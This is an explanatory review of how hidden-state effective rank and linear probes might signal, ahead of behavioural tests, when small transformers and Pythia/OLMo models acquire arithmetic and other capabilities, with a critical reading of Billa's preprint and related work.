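# Geometric change and linear probes as early signals of capability acquisition in transformer training

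## The question, the terms and the main experiment

A transformer, such as GPT-2 or one of its successors, is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples, a loss function measures how little probability the correct tokens received, and gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Over thousands of steps the model learns new skills, such as adding two numbers, and its answers often change late in training and within a short stretch. Researchers have therefore looked inside the model for earlier changes.

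### Hidden states, the output layer and checkpoints

A transformer has a vector of numbers for each token position. The vector starts as the token's entry in a lookup table plus a code for the position. Each layer then adds to the vector through an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms the result. The hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer. It contains 128 numbers in the smallest model discussed below.

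The output layer, also known as the unembedding, turns the last hidden state into a prediction. It is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of row $w_i$ with the hidden state $h$ is the score of token $i$, and a normalising function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h)}$$

If the model always gives its most probable token, it answers correctly only when the right token has the highest score. Two inputs with different correct answers may already produce clearly different hidden states while a wrong token still has the highest score. An early signal is possible because the hidden state can contain the information before the output layer uses it to produce the right answer. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) examines the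 geometry of the output layer's weights, which is separate from the geometry of hidden states.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one training step. Checkpoints let researchers measure the model at each saved step after training ends, including quantities nobody had thought of during the run. The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date an event in training.

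A behavioural test detects an ability only once the model has it. A developer who worries that a model may pick up a dangerous skill would rather know a few thousand steps ahead, with time to test more closely or stop the run. In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) gives this kind of safety monitoring as one motive for seeking an earlier signal and scientific understanding as the other, since an internal change that regularly comes before an ability is a clue to how the ability forms. But training changes nearly everything in a network, and a change that happens early in every run and for every task doesn't help predict any particular ability.

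### Emergent abilities and the metric objection

The interest in sudden change goes back to Wei and colleagues, who described "emergent abilities" of large language models in 2022. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their definition, an ability is emergent if models prompted with a few worked examples perform at chance below a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Multi-step reasoning is a standard example. The definition compares models of different sizes, and it implies that nobody could have predicted the large model's performance by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

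Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that the jump may come from the metric. Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers in which every token is correct, so it gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Per-token accuracy is the share of individual answer tokens that are correct, so it gives partial credit. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it gets a $k$-token answer right with probability $p^k$. At 80% per token, a three-token answer is right 51% of the time and a five-token answer 33% of the time. Results for other values are below.

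| Per-token accuracy | Three-token answer right | Five-token answer right | Eight-token answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

As the values in the first column rise steadily, those in the last column stay flat for a long stretch and then rise steeply, even though nothing sudden has happened inside the model. The size of the gap between the two measures depends on the assumption that errors are independent. If a model gets 80% of its answers entirely right and the other 20% entirely wrong, both measures are 80%. Real errors are partly correlated (a missed carry in addition, for instance, can spoil several digits at once), so $p^k$ somewhat overstates the penalty.

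Later work answers part of this objection. Du and colleagues related performance to pre-training loss, the model's average prediction error on its training text, instead of model size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found a tipping point in the loss that remained even with continuous metrics, and proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Loss also falls within a single training run, so this definition suits a comparison of checkpoints. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues observe that loss fails to explain how complex capabilities arise, so they study the geometry of hidden states.

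*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also covers a different criticism, that many supposedly emergent abilities are a by-product of in-context learning, the capacity to pick up a task from the prompt. This criticism is about what the abilities are, and it leaves open how suddenly in-context learning itself develops.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tests the metric explanation most directly. It trains the same kind of model repeatedly from different random seeds, and on addition the runs split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. To check whether the exact-match metric created this split, the paper replaces exact match with a continuous metric, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, since one wrong token is enough to fail an exact match. The two groups remain, so a threshold in the metric is not the whole cause, at least in this setting.

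The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), since extended with work from 2026, treats this two-group account as a third position in the debate. It also reports a re-analysis of public leaderboard results, covering 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks shows the classic sharp transition. This result is compatible with the two-group account and does not rule out jumps in individual models. If each run either fails or succeeds, and the share of successes rises with scale, the average over thousands of models will rise gradually even though individual runs do not.

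This also applies, though less directly, to studies of a single training run. Billa points out that when one model learns a task, even continuous measures follow an S-shaped curve from random to learned, so there is a real transition whose timing can be measured. But when the transition seems to happen depends on the metric, and so can any claim that an internal signal comes before it.

### Billa's experiment

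Billa, a researcher without an institutional affiliation, posted the single-author preprint in February 2026 and later revised and retitled it. Billa claims that on tasks that usually take more than about 2,500 steps to learn, the geometry of the hidden states generally changes before the model acquires the capability, and a linear classifier can read much of the answer from those states before the model reliably produces it. The early geometry separates hard tasks from easy ones but does not precisely predict the step at which each capability will appear. No independent replication is known.

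The experiment trains small GPT-2-style transformers on eight tasks whose correct answers a program can compute. A typical input is "ADD 23 45 =", and the model must produce the answer. Each task has three levels of difficulty.

| Task | Required answer | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The same digits | 3 digits | 5 digits | 8 digits |
| Reverse | The digits in reverse order | 3 digits | 5 digits | 8 digits |
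| Compare | LESS, EQUAL or GREATER | 1-digit numbers | 2-digit numbers | 3-digit numbers |
| Parity | ODD or EVEN | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
| Sort | The digits in ascending order | 3 digits | 5 digits | 8 digits |
| Add | The sum | 1 + 1 digits | 2 + 2 digits | 3 + 3 digits |
| Modulo | The remainder after division by *p* | *p* from 2 to 7 | *p* from 7 to 13 | *p* from 13 to 23 |
| Multiply | The product | 1 × 1 digits | 1 × 2 digits | 2 × 2 digits |

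The revised version uses six model sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Eight tasks at three levels on six models make 144 combinations, of which 142 meet the criterion for acquisition. An earlier version used five sizes, the largest with 85 million parameters, and had 120 combinations. The training details below come from the earlier version.

Every model trains on all the tasks at once. Each batch holds 64 examples, drawn evenly from the 24 pairs of task and level, so each pair receives between two and three examples per step on average, or about 6,700 by step 2,500. The program generates new examples throughout training, so there is no fixed training set to memorise. However, a model can still solve level 1, the easiest level, of parity or multiplication from memory alone, because there are only 16 strings of four bits and 100 ordered pairs of single digits.

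The vocabulary has 41 tokens, most of them single characters, and the loss counts only the answer tokens. The three smallest models train for 100,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0003, and the next two train for 200,000 steps at 0.0001. This makes it hard to separate the effect of model size from that of the learning rate, because a lower rate generally means less progress per step.

Checkpoints come every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000, and every 2,000 after that. In the revised version, each model has between 117 and 256 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the model answers a fixed set of 1,000 test questions for every pair of task and level.

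The 144 combinations amount to far fewer than 144 independent observations. Billa acknowledges this and estimates the effective number in the five-model version at closer to 40, one for each task on each model size. Counting the same way gives 48 for six models. The true number is probably lower, because the eight tasks on each model share the same weights and training run.

### When a capability counts as acquired

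Capability acquisition is the first training step at which accuracy on a task passes a set threshold and stays above it. In Billa's experiment, the threshold is 50% exact-match accuracy, and accuracy must stay above it for three consecutive checkpoints, which filters out brief spikes. Checkpoints are further apart later in training, so three of them span 200 steps early in training and 4,000 steps late in training. After step 50,000, the acquisition step is known only to within 2,000 steps.

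The 50% exact-match threshold is harder to reach on some tasks than on others. Under the independence assumption, it requires about 79% per-token accuracy for a three-token answer, 87% for five tokens and 92% for eight. The threshold is too low for parity, which has only two possible answers, so a model that has learned only to write ODD or EVEN scores about 50% by guessing. If 505 of the 1,000 test strings are odd, a model that always writes ODD counts as having acquired parity. Compare has nearly the same problem at its higher levels. If the program draws two three-digit numbers independently, they are almost never equal, and a guess between LESS and GREATER is right about half the time.

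This seems to have affected the acquisition steps in the earlier version. Level 2 of parity takes the third-smallest model 3,900 steps and the next one up 100. The smallest model takes 1,400 steps on level 1 of compare, where ties are common and guesses are less often right, and 300 on the harder levels. This is an inference from the design, but it is a reason to put little weight on the acquisition steps for these two tasks. The main claim is based on addition, modulo and multiplication, which have many possible answers and are less affected.

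Billa varied the threshold from 30% to 70% and the waiting period from three checkpoints to ten, and reports that individual dates moved while the general findings held. The dates deserve some caution because two appendix tables of acquisition steps, from different versions of the preprint, differ widely. One uses a rule of five consecutive checkpoints and puts level 3 of sort on the smallest model at step 18,000; the other uses a rule of three and puts it at step 1,800. For level 1 of copy on the same model, the stricter rule gives the earlier step, 200 rather than 700. That is impossible with the same run and the same threshold, because any five consecutive checkpoints include three.

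### Why accuracy and not log-probability

Billa also records a continuous measure, which might be a better choice given the metric objection. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct answer token, averaged over the test set. It starts near −3.7, the value for a uniform guess among 41 tokens, and ends near −0.01 for a task the model has mastered. The obvious way to date learning on this scale is to find the step at which the average passes the midpoint between its first and last values.

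That midpoint comes 3 to 15 times earlier than acquisition by accuracy, when the model still gets only 0 to 15% of answers right. It comes early because halfway between −3.7 and −0.01 is about −1.86, which corresponds to a typical probability of only 16% for the correct token. A model that has learned only that answers consist of digits, and guesses evenly among the ten, is already at −2.3, three quarters of the way from the start to the midpoint. Much of the rise to the midpoint therefore reflects learning the format of the answer. The main results use accuracy because it is a better measure of when a model can do a task.

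Billa attributes the gap between the two dates to the length of the answers. If each digit is right 80% of the time, a four-digit product is entirely right only about 41% of the time. Length does explain part of the gap. In the earlier version, the average gap is threefold for compare and fifteenfold for multiplication, as one would expect. But copy and sort have answers of exactly the same lengths, and the gap is three- to fourfold for copy and five- to ninefold for sort, so how the model learns the task must matter too.

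Dating acquisition by accuracy makes it easier for any internal signal to come first, because accuracy moves later than log-probability. Suppose log-probability passes its midpoint at step 2,000, the geometry changes at step 5,000 and accuracy passes 50% at step 8,000. The geometric change then leads accuracy by 3,000 steps and trails log-probability by 3,000. An earlier version of the preprint wrongly concluded from this order that any geometric signal that leads accuracy must lead log-probability by even more, so that the reported leads were conservative. Someone who only wants to know that a model has begun to learn a task may get an earlier warning from the log-probability of the right answers than from any measure of geometry, and log-probability takes almost no computation to measure.

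### Pythia and OLMo

Small models trained on eight artificial tasks differ greatly from a language model trained on general text, so researchers also use public models whose makers released the checkpoints along with the final weights. Pythia, which Biderman and colleagues published in 2023, consists of 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each, taken at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. OLMo is a similar family. Li and colleagues use OLMo models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion. Billa uses Pythia to see whether the findings from the small models also hold for language models.

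The Pythia test differs from the small-model experiment in both its training data and its prompts. The addition problems used to measure a small model's hidden states are the same kind of input the model trains on at every step. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text in which three-digit sums are rare. Billa had to write separate prompts for arithmetic, grammar, factual recall and other skills, and some of the sets were very small, with 16 prompts for in-context learning and 26 for logical deduction. If the early signal does not appear in Pythia, it may therefore be absent from ordinary language models, or the prompts may have been too few and too unlike the training text to show it.

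## How hidden states lose and regain dimensions during training

Hidden states in Billa's smallest model have 128 dimensions, but the states for a set of prompts may vary along fewer. If they all lie close to one line, a single number per prompt describes them almost completely. Early in training, the hidden states of both small transformers and large language models shrink towards a few directions, and later they spread out again. An effective rank tracks this change by estimating how many directions the hidden states vary along.

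### RankMe

RankMe is the effective rank that both Billa and Li and colleagues use. Billa computes it separately for each task, in five steps:

1. Run the model on 200 examples of the task, record the hidden states after the last layer, and stack them as the rows of a matrix.
2. Compute the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ of the matrix. Each one measures how far the rows extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions.
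3. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ that add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares. It is zero when one direction has the whole sum and highest when all the shares are equal.
5. Raise $e$ to the power of the entropy.

As a formula:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

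Three equal singular values have shares of one third each and an entropy of $\ln 3$, so RankMe is 3.0. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.64, so RankMe is about 1.9. The hidden states still vary in three directions, but much less in two of them than in the third.

Li and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different quantity. They calculate the shares from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Squaring gives the largest direction more weight, so the same hidden states get a lower value. The two values can differ greatly, as a few made-up cases show.

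| Singular values | RankMe from singular values (Billa) | RankMe from their squares (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1, 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 360 once, then 1 forty times | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The formula that Li and colleagues use also assumes that the hidden states average to zero. Billa's earlier version describes no step to ensure this, and without one, an offset shared by all the hidden states counts as a separate direction. The two studies can therefore confirm each other on when the rank falls and rises, but not on how high it is.

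The last two rows of the table matter for Billa's results because a RankMe of 2.0 can come from either two equal directions or one dominant direction and a long tail of minor ones.

RankMe also does not measure which features the directions represent. Rotating all the hidden states together, or multiplying them by ten, leaves it unchanged. If a model replaced a direction that tracks whether a number is even with an equally strong one that tracks its last digit, RankMe would stay the same.

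The choice of rows can even create an apparent collapse. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, trained small networks without attention on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which each token depends only on the one before it. For one chain that tends to stay among the same few tokens for a long time, the effective rank seemed to fall 6.5-fold from the first layer to the last when they averaged the hidden states over each sequence. It didn't fall at all when they kept every position as a separate row. The averages formed clusters because the sequences were already clustered.

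### The eigenvalue decay measure

Li and colleagues report a second measure, alpha-ReQ, which describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink from the largest to the smallest. They find that the eigenvalues of language models roughly follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th largest eigenvalue and alpha-ReQ is the exponent $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first. If $\alpha$ is 2, it is a hundredth. A higher alpha-ReQ thus means that more of the variation lies in a few directions, and RankMe is lower. With 100 eigenvalues that follow the law exactly, RankMe as Li and colleagues define it is about 40 for $\alpha = 1$ and about 5 for $\alpha = 2$.

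Unlike RankMe, alpha-ReQ doesn't depend on the width of the model, so it is better suited to comparing models of different sizes. If the number of eigenvalues grows from 100 to 1,000 while $\alpha$ stays at 1, RankMe rises from about 40 to about 180, even though the eigenvalues decay at the same rate.

### Three phases in language models

Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) applied both measures to checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models and a range of Pythia models. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens, and took the last layer's hidden state at the last token. The loss falls almost steadily during training, while RankMe falls, rises and falls again.

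The initial collapse, which Li and colleagues call "warmup", is short and happens while the learning rate climbs to its peak. Models at this point, such as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 at step 1,000, produce repetitive text that has little to do with the prompt.

RankMe then grows two- to threefold in an "entropy-seeking" phase, during which the models increasingly reproduce short phrases from their training data. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing each Pythia model with an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training corpus and counts which tokens follow it there. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, that stretch is at most five tokens long in 89% of cases, so agreement with the ∞-gram model mostly reflects memory for short phrases. The agreement rises throughout the phase, peaks near its end, and then levels off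 or declines slightly.

In the third, "compression-seeking" phase, the variation concentrates again in the strongest directions. Accuracy on TriviaQA stays close to zero for much of training, then rises steeply at about the time phrase memorisation levels off, with most of the gain coming during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improves during both expansion and compression. The phases can also repeat, as in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, whose hidden states expand and compress again late in training.

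The pattern appears consistently in both model families, in Pythia models below 1 billion parameters, in intermediate layers as well as the last, and with different datasets, passage lengths and numbers of passages. The evidence linking it to ability is weaker. Across the checkpoints of each model, SciQ accuracy correlates negatively with RankMe, from −0.62 in the smaller OLMo-2 to −0.89 in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. But any two quantities that drift during training will correlate, and the very small p-values that Li and colleagues report are hard to interpret because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical. SciQ accuracy also improves while RankMe is rising, so the negative correlation can't hold in every phase. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

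An ablation by Li and colleagues shows that a model can depend on its weaker directions even when its hidden states have a low rank. They projected the hidden states of fully trained models onto the ten strongest directions and discarded the rest. SciQ accuracy fell from 84% to 23% in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and from 97% to 16% in the larger OLMo-2. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. Removing only the ten strongest directions changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Li and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions, which contribute least to RankMe, carry critical information for the task.

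The same measures both rise and fall when developers train a pretrained language model further. In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, RankMe rises during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and during preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. It falls during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model solves more after reinforcement learning than before if it gets 16 attempts at each, but fewer if it gets 256, so the fall in rank accompanies a gain or a loss of ability depending on the number of attempts.

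### A toy model of the phases

Li and colleagues also tried to explain why training produces these phases. Their toy model replaces the transformer with a single matrix that turns each input into a short vector of features. It keeps the output layer and the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

Let $f$ be the matrix of features, with one row per example, and $W$ the matrix of output weights. Let $A$ be the matrix of errors, whose entries are the predicted probabilities, minus 1 for the correct token. With a dot for the rate of change and $\eta$ for the learning rate, gradient descent gives

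$$\dot f = -\eta A W^{\top}, \qquad \dot W = -\eta f^{\top} A$$

The features change according to the output weights, and the output weights change according to the features. It follows that $f^{\top} f$ and $W W^{\top}$ always change at the same rate. If they start out equal they remain equal, and then the features and the output weights have the same singular values and share the same directions in feature space. Each singular value obeys

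$$|\dot\sigma_i| = \eta\, |g_i|\, \sigma_i$$

where $g_i$ measures how much of the current error lies along direction $i$. Two tendencies follow. Directions that are already strong grow faster in absolute terms, so new information tends to go into them. At the start of training, $g_i$ also scales with the number of examples of the most common token, so the model learns frequent tokens before rare ones.

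The equation produces compression only if the stronger direction also has the larger $g_i$, which depends on the data. If singular values of 2 and 1 both double, they become 4 and 2, their shares stay at two thirds and one third, and RankMe doesn't change.

In the simulations, the features of frequent tokens separate first, and the features and output weights line up. Both then expand as the predictions for frequent tokens become more confident, and RankMe rises. Finally, the rare tokens separate from one another. Because there are fewer feature dimensions than tokens, the model has to reuse existing directions. Most of the new information goes into the strongest direction, so RankMe falls.

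Li and colleagues removed the conditions one at a time. RankMe keeps rising and the compression disappears when the tokens are equally frequent, or when there are three feature dimensions for four tokens. Three dimensions are enough because only the differences between the four scores matter. When squared error replaces cross-entropy, RankMe rises quickly and then stays flat. The skewed frequencies and the lack of dimensions therefore explain the late compression. But all of these controls still begin with a "warmup", so the initial collapse must have some other cause.

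The derivation assumes linear features and inputs so different from one another that learning about one doesn't affect the rest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption holds for a language model. Still, the toy model would lead us to expect a collapse and a recovery without a late compression in Billa's experiment, because at least 128 dimensions are enough room for 41 tokens.

### Collapse floors for single tasks

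Li and colleagues measure hidden states over general text, whereas Billa measures them for one task at a time and finds the early collapse for every task and at every model size. RankMe reaches its lowest value, the collapse floor, within the first 200 to 1,000 steps, while the learning rate is still rising to its peak. The exact step is uncertain because Billa computed RankMe at 206 checkpoints for the two smallest models but only 76 for the next larger one. Billa estimates that the coarser spacing can shift the minimum by a few hundred steps.

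The floor differs by task. The earlier version of the preprint lists it for four tasks, averaged over five model sizes. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a low value means the floor hardly depends on model size.

| Task | Mean floor | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 2.12 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Add | 3.93 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
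| Multiply | 5.25 | 2.18 | 0.42 |
| Sort | 6.16 | 3.01 | 0.49 |

The floor is close to 2 in every model for modulo, but it rises with model size for multiplication and sort. The revised version, with six sizes, still puts the modulo floor at about 2.0, but the coefficient of variation has doubled to 0.16. The same version gives the coefficient for multiplication as 0.35 in one place and 0.42 in another. The modulo floor still varies less than the multiplication floor, but the difference is smaller than it first seemed.

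Billa interprets the floor as the smallest number of dimensions a task needs, and thinks larger models preserve more structure than this minimum when the task is complex. The floor does not measure difficulty, because sort has a higher average floor than multiplication, but every model acquires sort thousands of steps sooner at the middle level.

After the collapse, the hidden states regain dimensions at different rates. In the earlier version, RankMe for addition recovers to between 8 and 12 before the model acquires the task, and for multiplication it passes 15. The higher value for multiplication may reflect longer training rather than a need for richer hidden states, since a model that takes 40,000 steps to learn the task has that many steps in which its RankMe can grow. Billa makes this point about the correlation of 0.74 between the size of the recovery and the time of acquisition,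 and attributes both to the difficulty of the task.

### Does the modulo floor reflect a solution?

RankMe falls to about 2, and this value hardly changes with model size, so it seems to depend on the task. Billa proposes that it reflects the circular arrangement of remainders. Counting modulo 7 returns to 0 after 6, so the remainders fit naturally on a circle, which needs two dimensions. Earlier work on modular addition found networks that represent numbers this way, through Fourier components. If this explanation is right, RankMe falls to 2 because the solution needs only two dimensions.

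The timing is evidence against the floor being the geometry of the solution. The models reach the floor by step 1,000 at the latest, but they acquire level 2 of modulo at least 2,500 steps later, between step 3,500 in the largest model and step 6,500 in the smallest. If the floor were the geometry of the solution, the models would have the solution for thousands of steps while still getting most answers wrong. The largest model does acquire the easiest level by step 900, but the smallest needs 3,200 steps, and both have about the same floor.

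The task is also a poor match for the circuit. The known Fourier solution adds two numbers modulo a fixed number. Billa's task involves no addition, and level 2 uses the divisors 7, 11 and 13. The remainders form a different circle for each divisor, and it isn't obvious that one pair of dimensions could represent all three circles.

A simpler possibility is that a model at the floor has learned only which answers are common. At level 2, if the inputs are evenly spread, the remainder is 0 in about 10% of examples and 12 in fewer than 3%, because 12 is possible only when the divisor is 13. A model can reduce its loss considerably by learning these frequencies without doing any arithmetic. It would then give almost the same prediction for every prompt. Its hidden states would share one dominant direction, and the remaining variation would form a tail of small singular values. Such a spectrum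 can have a RankMe of 2.0, as in the made-up example with one large and forty small singular values.

A slightly better model might use the divisor, since a remainder after division by 7 can't be 9. If its hidden states depended only on the divisor, there would be only three of them at level 2, and RankMe could not exceed 3. That limit is also close to the observed floor, and the model would still answer only about one question in ten correctly.

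Observations of other models fit this account. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes a similar collapse in small transformers on algorithmic tasks, along with a tendency to repeat the same token. The paper then looks for both in early checkpoints of public language models. It has each model generate eight tokens per question and compares the hidden states at those positions. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the last layer's hidden states are very similar early in training, and for many prompts the model repeats one token, such as a line break. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 shows similar patterns. A model that answers every question with line breaks has clearly not found a compact solution. However, the paper compares positions within one answer, whereas Billa compares examples of a task, so the two collapses may not be the same thing.

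The experiment by Haggi-Mani and Rish comes close to a direct test, and it suggests that learning only token frequencies can accompany a collapse in rank but doesn't guarantee one. Their networks must fill in a missing token without seeing its neighbours, so the best they can do is learn how frequent each of the 16 tokens is. On a chain where the influence of past tokens fades quickly, training lowers the effective rank from about 16 to 14.4 in the first layer and from about 15 to 1.7 in the last. On a chain where that influence fades slowly, the networks can still learn only frequencies, but the rank stays between about 8 and 11 in every layer.

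The comparison with Billa's models is also loose in other ways. These networks have no attention, and in the fast chain the middle layers collapse only after step 8,000. The loss is computed only on the missing tokens, while the rank is measured at positions where no token is missing. Haggi-Mani and Rish list this mismatch as a limitation.

Billa suggests testing whether the modulo floor is still 2.0 in a model with billions of parameters, which would mean that it reflects the intrinsic dimension of the task. This test wouldn't distinguish between the two readings, because the frequencies of the answers don't depend on model size either. A better control would be to train on the same prompts with the answers shuffled among them, which would keep the frequencies the same but leave no arithmetic to learn. If the floor remained at 2.0, that would rule out the Fourier reading, while a clearly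 different floor would count in its favour.

The frequency account doesn't explain why the floor rises with model size for multiplication but hardly changes for modulo. Wider hidden states leave room for a longer tail of minor directions, but that should affect both tasks. The rise may instead come from the larger models' lower learning rate. For modulo, the frequency account still fits the timing better than a Fourier solution does.

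### Stronger collapse in deeper layers

Billa also computed RankMe after every layer for eight tasks on each of four models with at least four layers. In all 32 cases, RankMe at the collapse minimum is lower in the last layer than in the first. The reduction ranges from 30% for easy tasks on small models to 84%, and Billa reports that RankMe falls with every layer. The earlier version gives the values for modulo in three of the models.

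| Parameters | Layers | RankMe after the first layer | RankMe after the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 4 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| 7.4 million | 6 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| 25.2 million | 8 | 14.8 | 2.3 |

After the model acquires a task, the middle layers regain dimensions while the last layer stays compressed. Billa calls the whole pattern "top-down propagation" and contrasts it with the common view that networks learn simple features in early layers first and combine them in later ones. In Billa's account, training first fixes the form of the model's output, then adjusts the earlier layers to support it.

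The measurements don't fully support the word "propagation". A lower RankMe in the last layer at one moment shows that the collapse is deeper there, but not that it began there. Evidence of an order in time would be RankMe falling in the last layer before it falls in the first. This would be hard to detect with a checkpoint only every 100 steps, since the collapse may be over in 200.

The architecture could produce this pattern even if all the layers change at the same time. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the state after the first layer still consists largely of the token's entry in the lookup table, which varies with the input. If every layer adds something similar for all prompts, these additions make up a growing part of the hidden state at each successive layer, and RankMe falls. The networks that Haggi-Mani and Rish trained also add each layer's output to the running total,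 and on the fast chain their effective rank falls steadily from the first layer to the last.

In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, Chen and Luo (2025) analysed theoretically how a transformer's weights change during training when they start out very small. They distinguish two groups of matrices, both present in every layer. The query and key matrices determine how much each position attends to the others. The value and feed-forward matrices, which Chen and Luo call "outer" parameters, determine what the layer does with the information.

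The order follows from the sizes of the terms. Suppose all the weights start with magnitudes of about $\varepsilon$, a small number. The attention scores contain the product of the query and key matrices, so they are of order $\varepsilon^2$, and the layer gives nearly equal attention to every position. The output is then roughly the average of the inputs multiplied by the value matrix and two feed-forward matrices, which is of order $\varepsilon^3$. The query and key matrices affect the output only through much smaller terms, so they hardly change at first. Meanwhile, the value and feed-forward matrices grow, and the rows of the value matrix align with a single direction, the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels. Chen and Luo call this alignment condensation.

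Once the outer matrices have nearly settled, the query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ start to move. To a first approximation they follow

$$\dot W_Q = F W_K, \qquad \dot W_K = F^{\top} W_Q$$

where the matrix $F$ depends on the data and on the outer weights, which by now are almost constant. In a linear system of this kind the strongest direction of $F$ grows fastest and eventually outweighs the others. If $F$ has a single largest singular value, both matrices approach rank 1 once one divides out their overall size.

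The proof covers a one-layer model with two possible answers and small initial weights, and it assumes that the weights reach certain configurations during training. Chen and Luo checked these assumptions in a one-layer model on synthetic data, where nearly all the weights met the alignment condition within 200 steps. They then trained a two-layer model on Wikipedia text and saw the same order. The outer matrices in both layers condensed while the loss fell quickly, and the query and key matrices collapsed later, after the loss plateaued.

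This order concerns kinds of matrices, so it neither confirms nor contradicts an order of layers. In the Wikipedia experiment, the outer matrices of both layers condense in the same phase. The theory also describes weights, not hidden states, and doesn't predict the depth at which a collapse should be strongest. But it is relevant to the modulo floor. A model that attends equally to every position can use the average of the tokens in a prompt but not their arrangement, so it can learn how frequent the answers are but not how to divide one number by another. If Billa's models go through such a stage, we would expect a collapse before they learn any arithmetic. Nobody has shown that they do, and their weights may not start out small enough for the theory to apply.

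### Freezing a layer

All the evidence for the top-down account so far comes from observation. To intervene, Billa retrained the smallest model, which has two layers, and kept the weights of one layer fixed for the first 1,000 steps. If the last layer must settle first, freezing it should delay learning more than freezing the layer near the input. These are the acquisition steps for the hardest level of the three slowest tasks:

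| Task | No freezing | Last layer frozen | First layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 19,500 | 33,500 | 11,500 |
| Modulo | 16,000 | 16,500 | 18,500 |
| Multiply | Not acquired | 84,000 | Not acquired |

Addition fits the prediction: freezing the last layer delays it by 14,000 steps, and freezing the first layer speeds it up by 8,000. Modulo shows the opposite pattern, with a longer delay when the first layer is frozen. The model acquires multiplication only when its last layer is frozen, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this layer must settle first. Freezing the last layer delays all five easier tasks, by 200 to 1,500 steps. But a model with half its trainable layers frozen for the first 1,000 steps would probably be late on tasks it normally learns within that time, whichever layer must settle first.

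The result for addition did not replicate with a different random seed. In the second run, freezing either layer delayed acquisition. A model with six layers also showed no consistent difference between the two conditions. Ordinary variation between runs may be large enough to explain the effects. Without any freezing, the same size of model acquires the hardest level of addition at step 19,500 in this experiment and at step 7,500 in Billa's main table. That gap of 12,000 steps is larger than the apparent benefit of freezing the first layer and nearly as large as the harm from freezing the last. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence for the top-down account.

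## What linear probes find before the model can answer

RankMe doesn't measure whether the directions it counts contain anything useful for the task, so Billa trained linear probes on the same hidden states. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states, here the correct next token, while the model's weights stay fixed. If the probe correctly predicts answers that the model still gets wrong, the hidden states contain information about the answer that doesn't yet show in the output.

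Alain and Bengio (2017) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a network to measure how easily it could decode task-relevant information from that layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites their work as an early and influential example of linear probing.

### Two linear readouts

Billa's procedure has five steps:

1. Run a checkpoint on 200 examples of one task.
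2. Record the last layer's hidden states at the answer positions.
3. Fit a logistic regression on 80% of the data to predict the correct next token from the hidden state.
4. Measure how often the probe is right on the remaining 20%.
5. Repeat this at the other checkpoints, with a new probe each time.

For "ADD 23 45 =", the answer is 68, so the probe should predict 6 from the hidden state at the equals sign and 8 from the hidden state at the 6.

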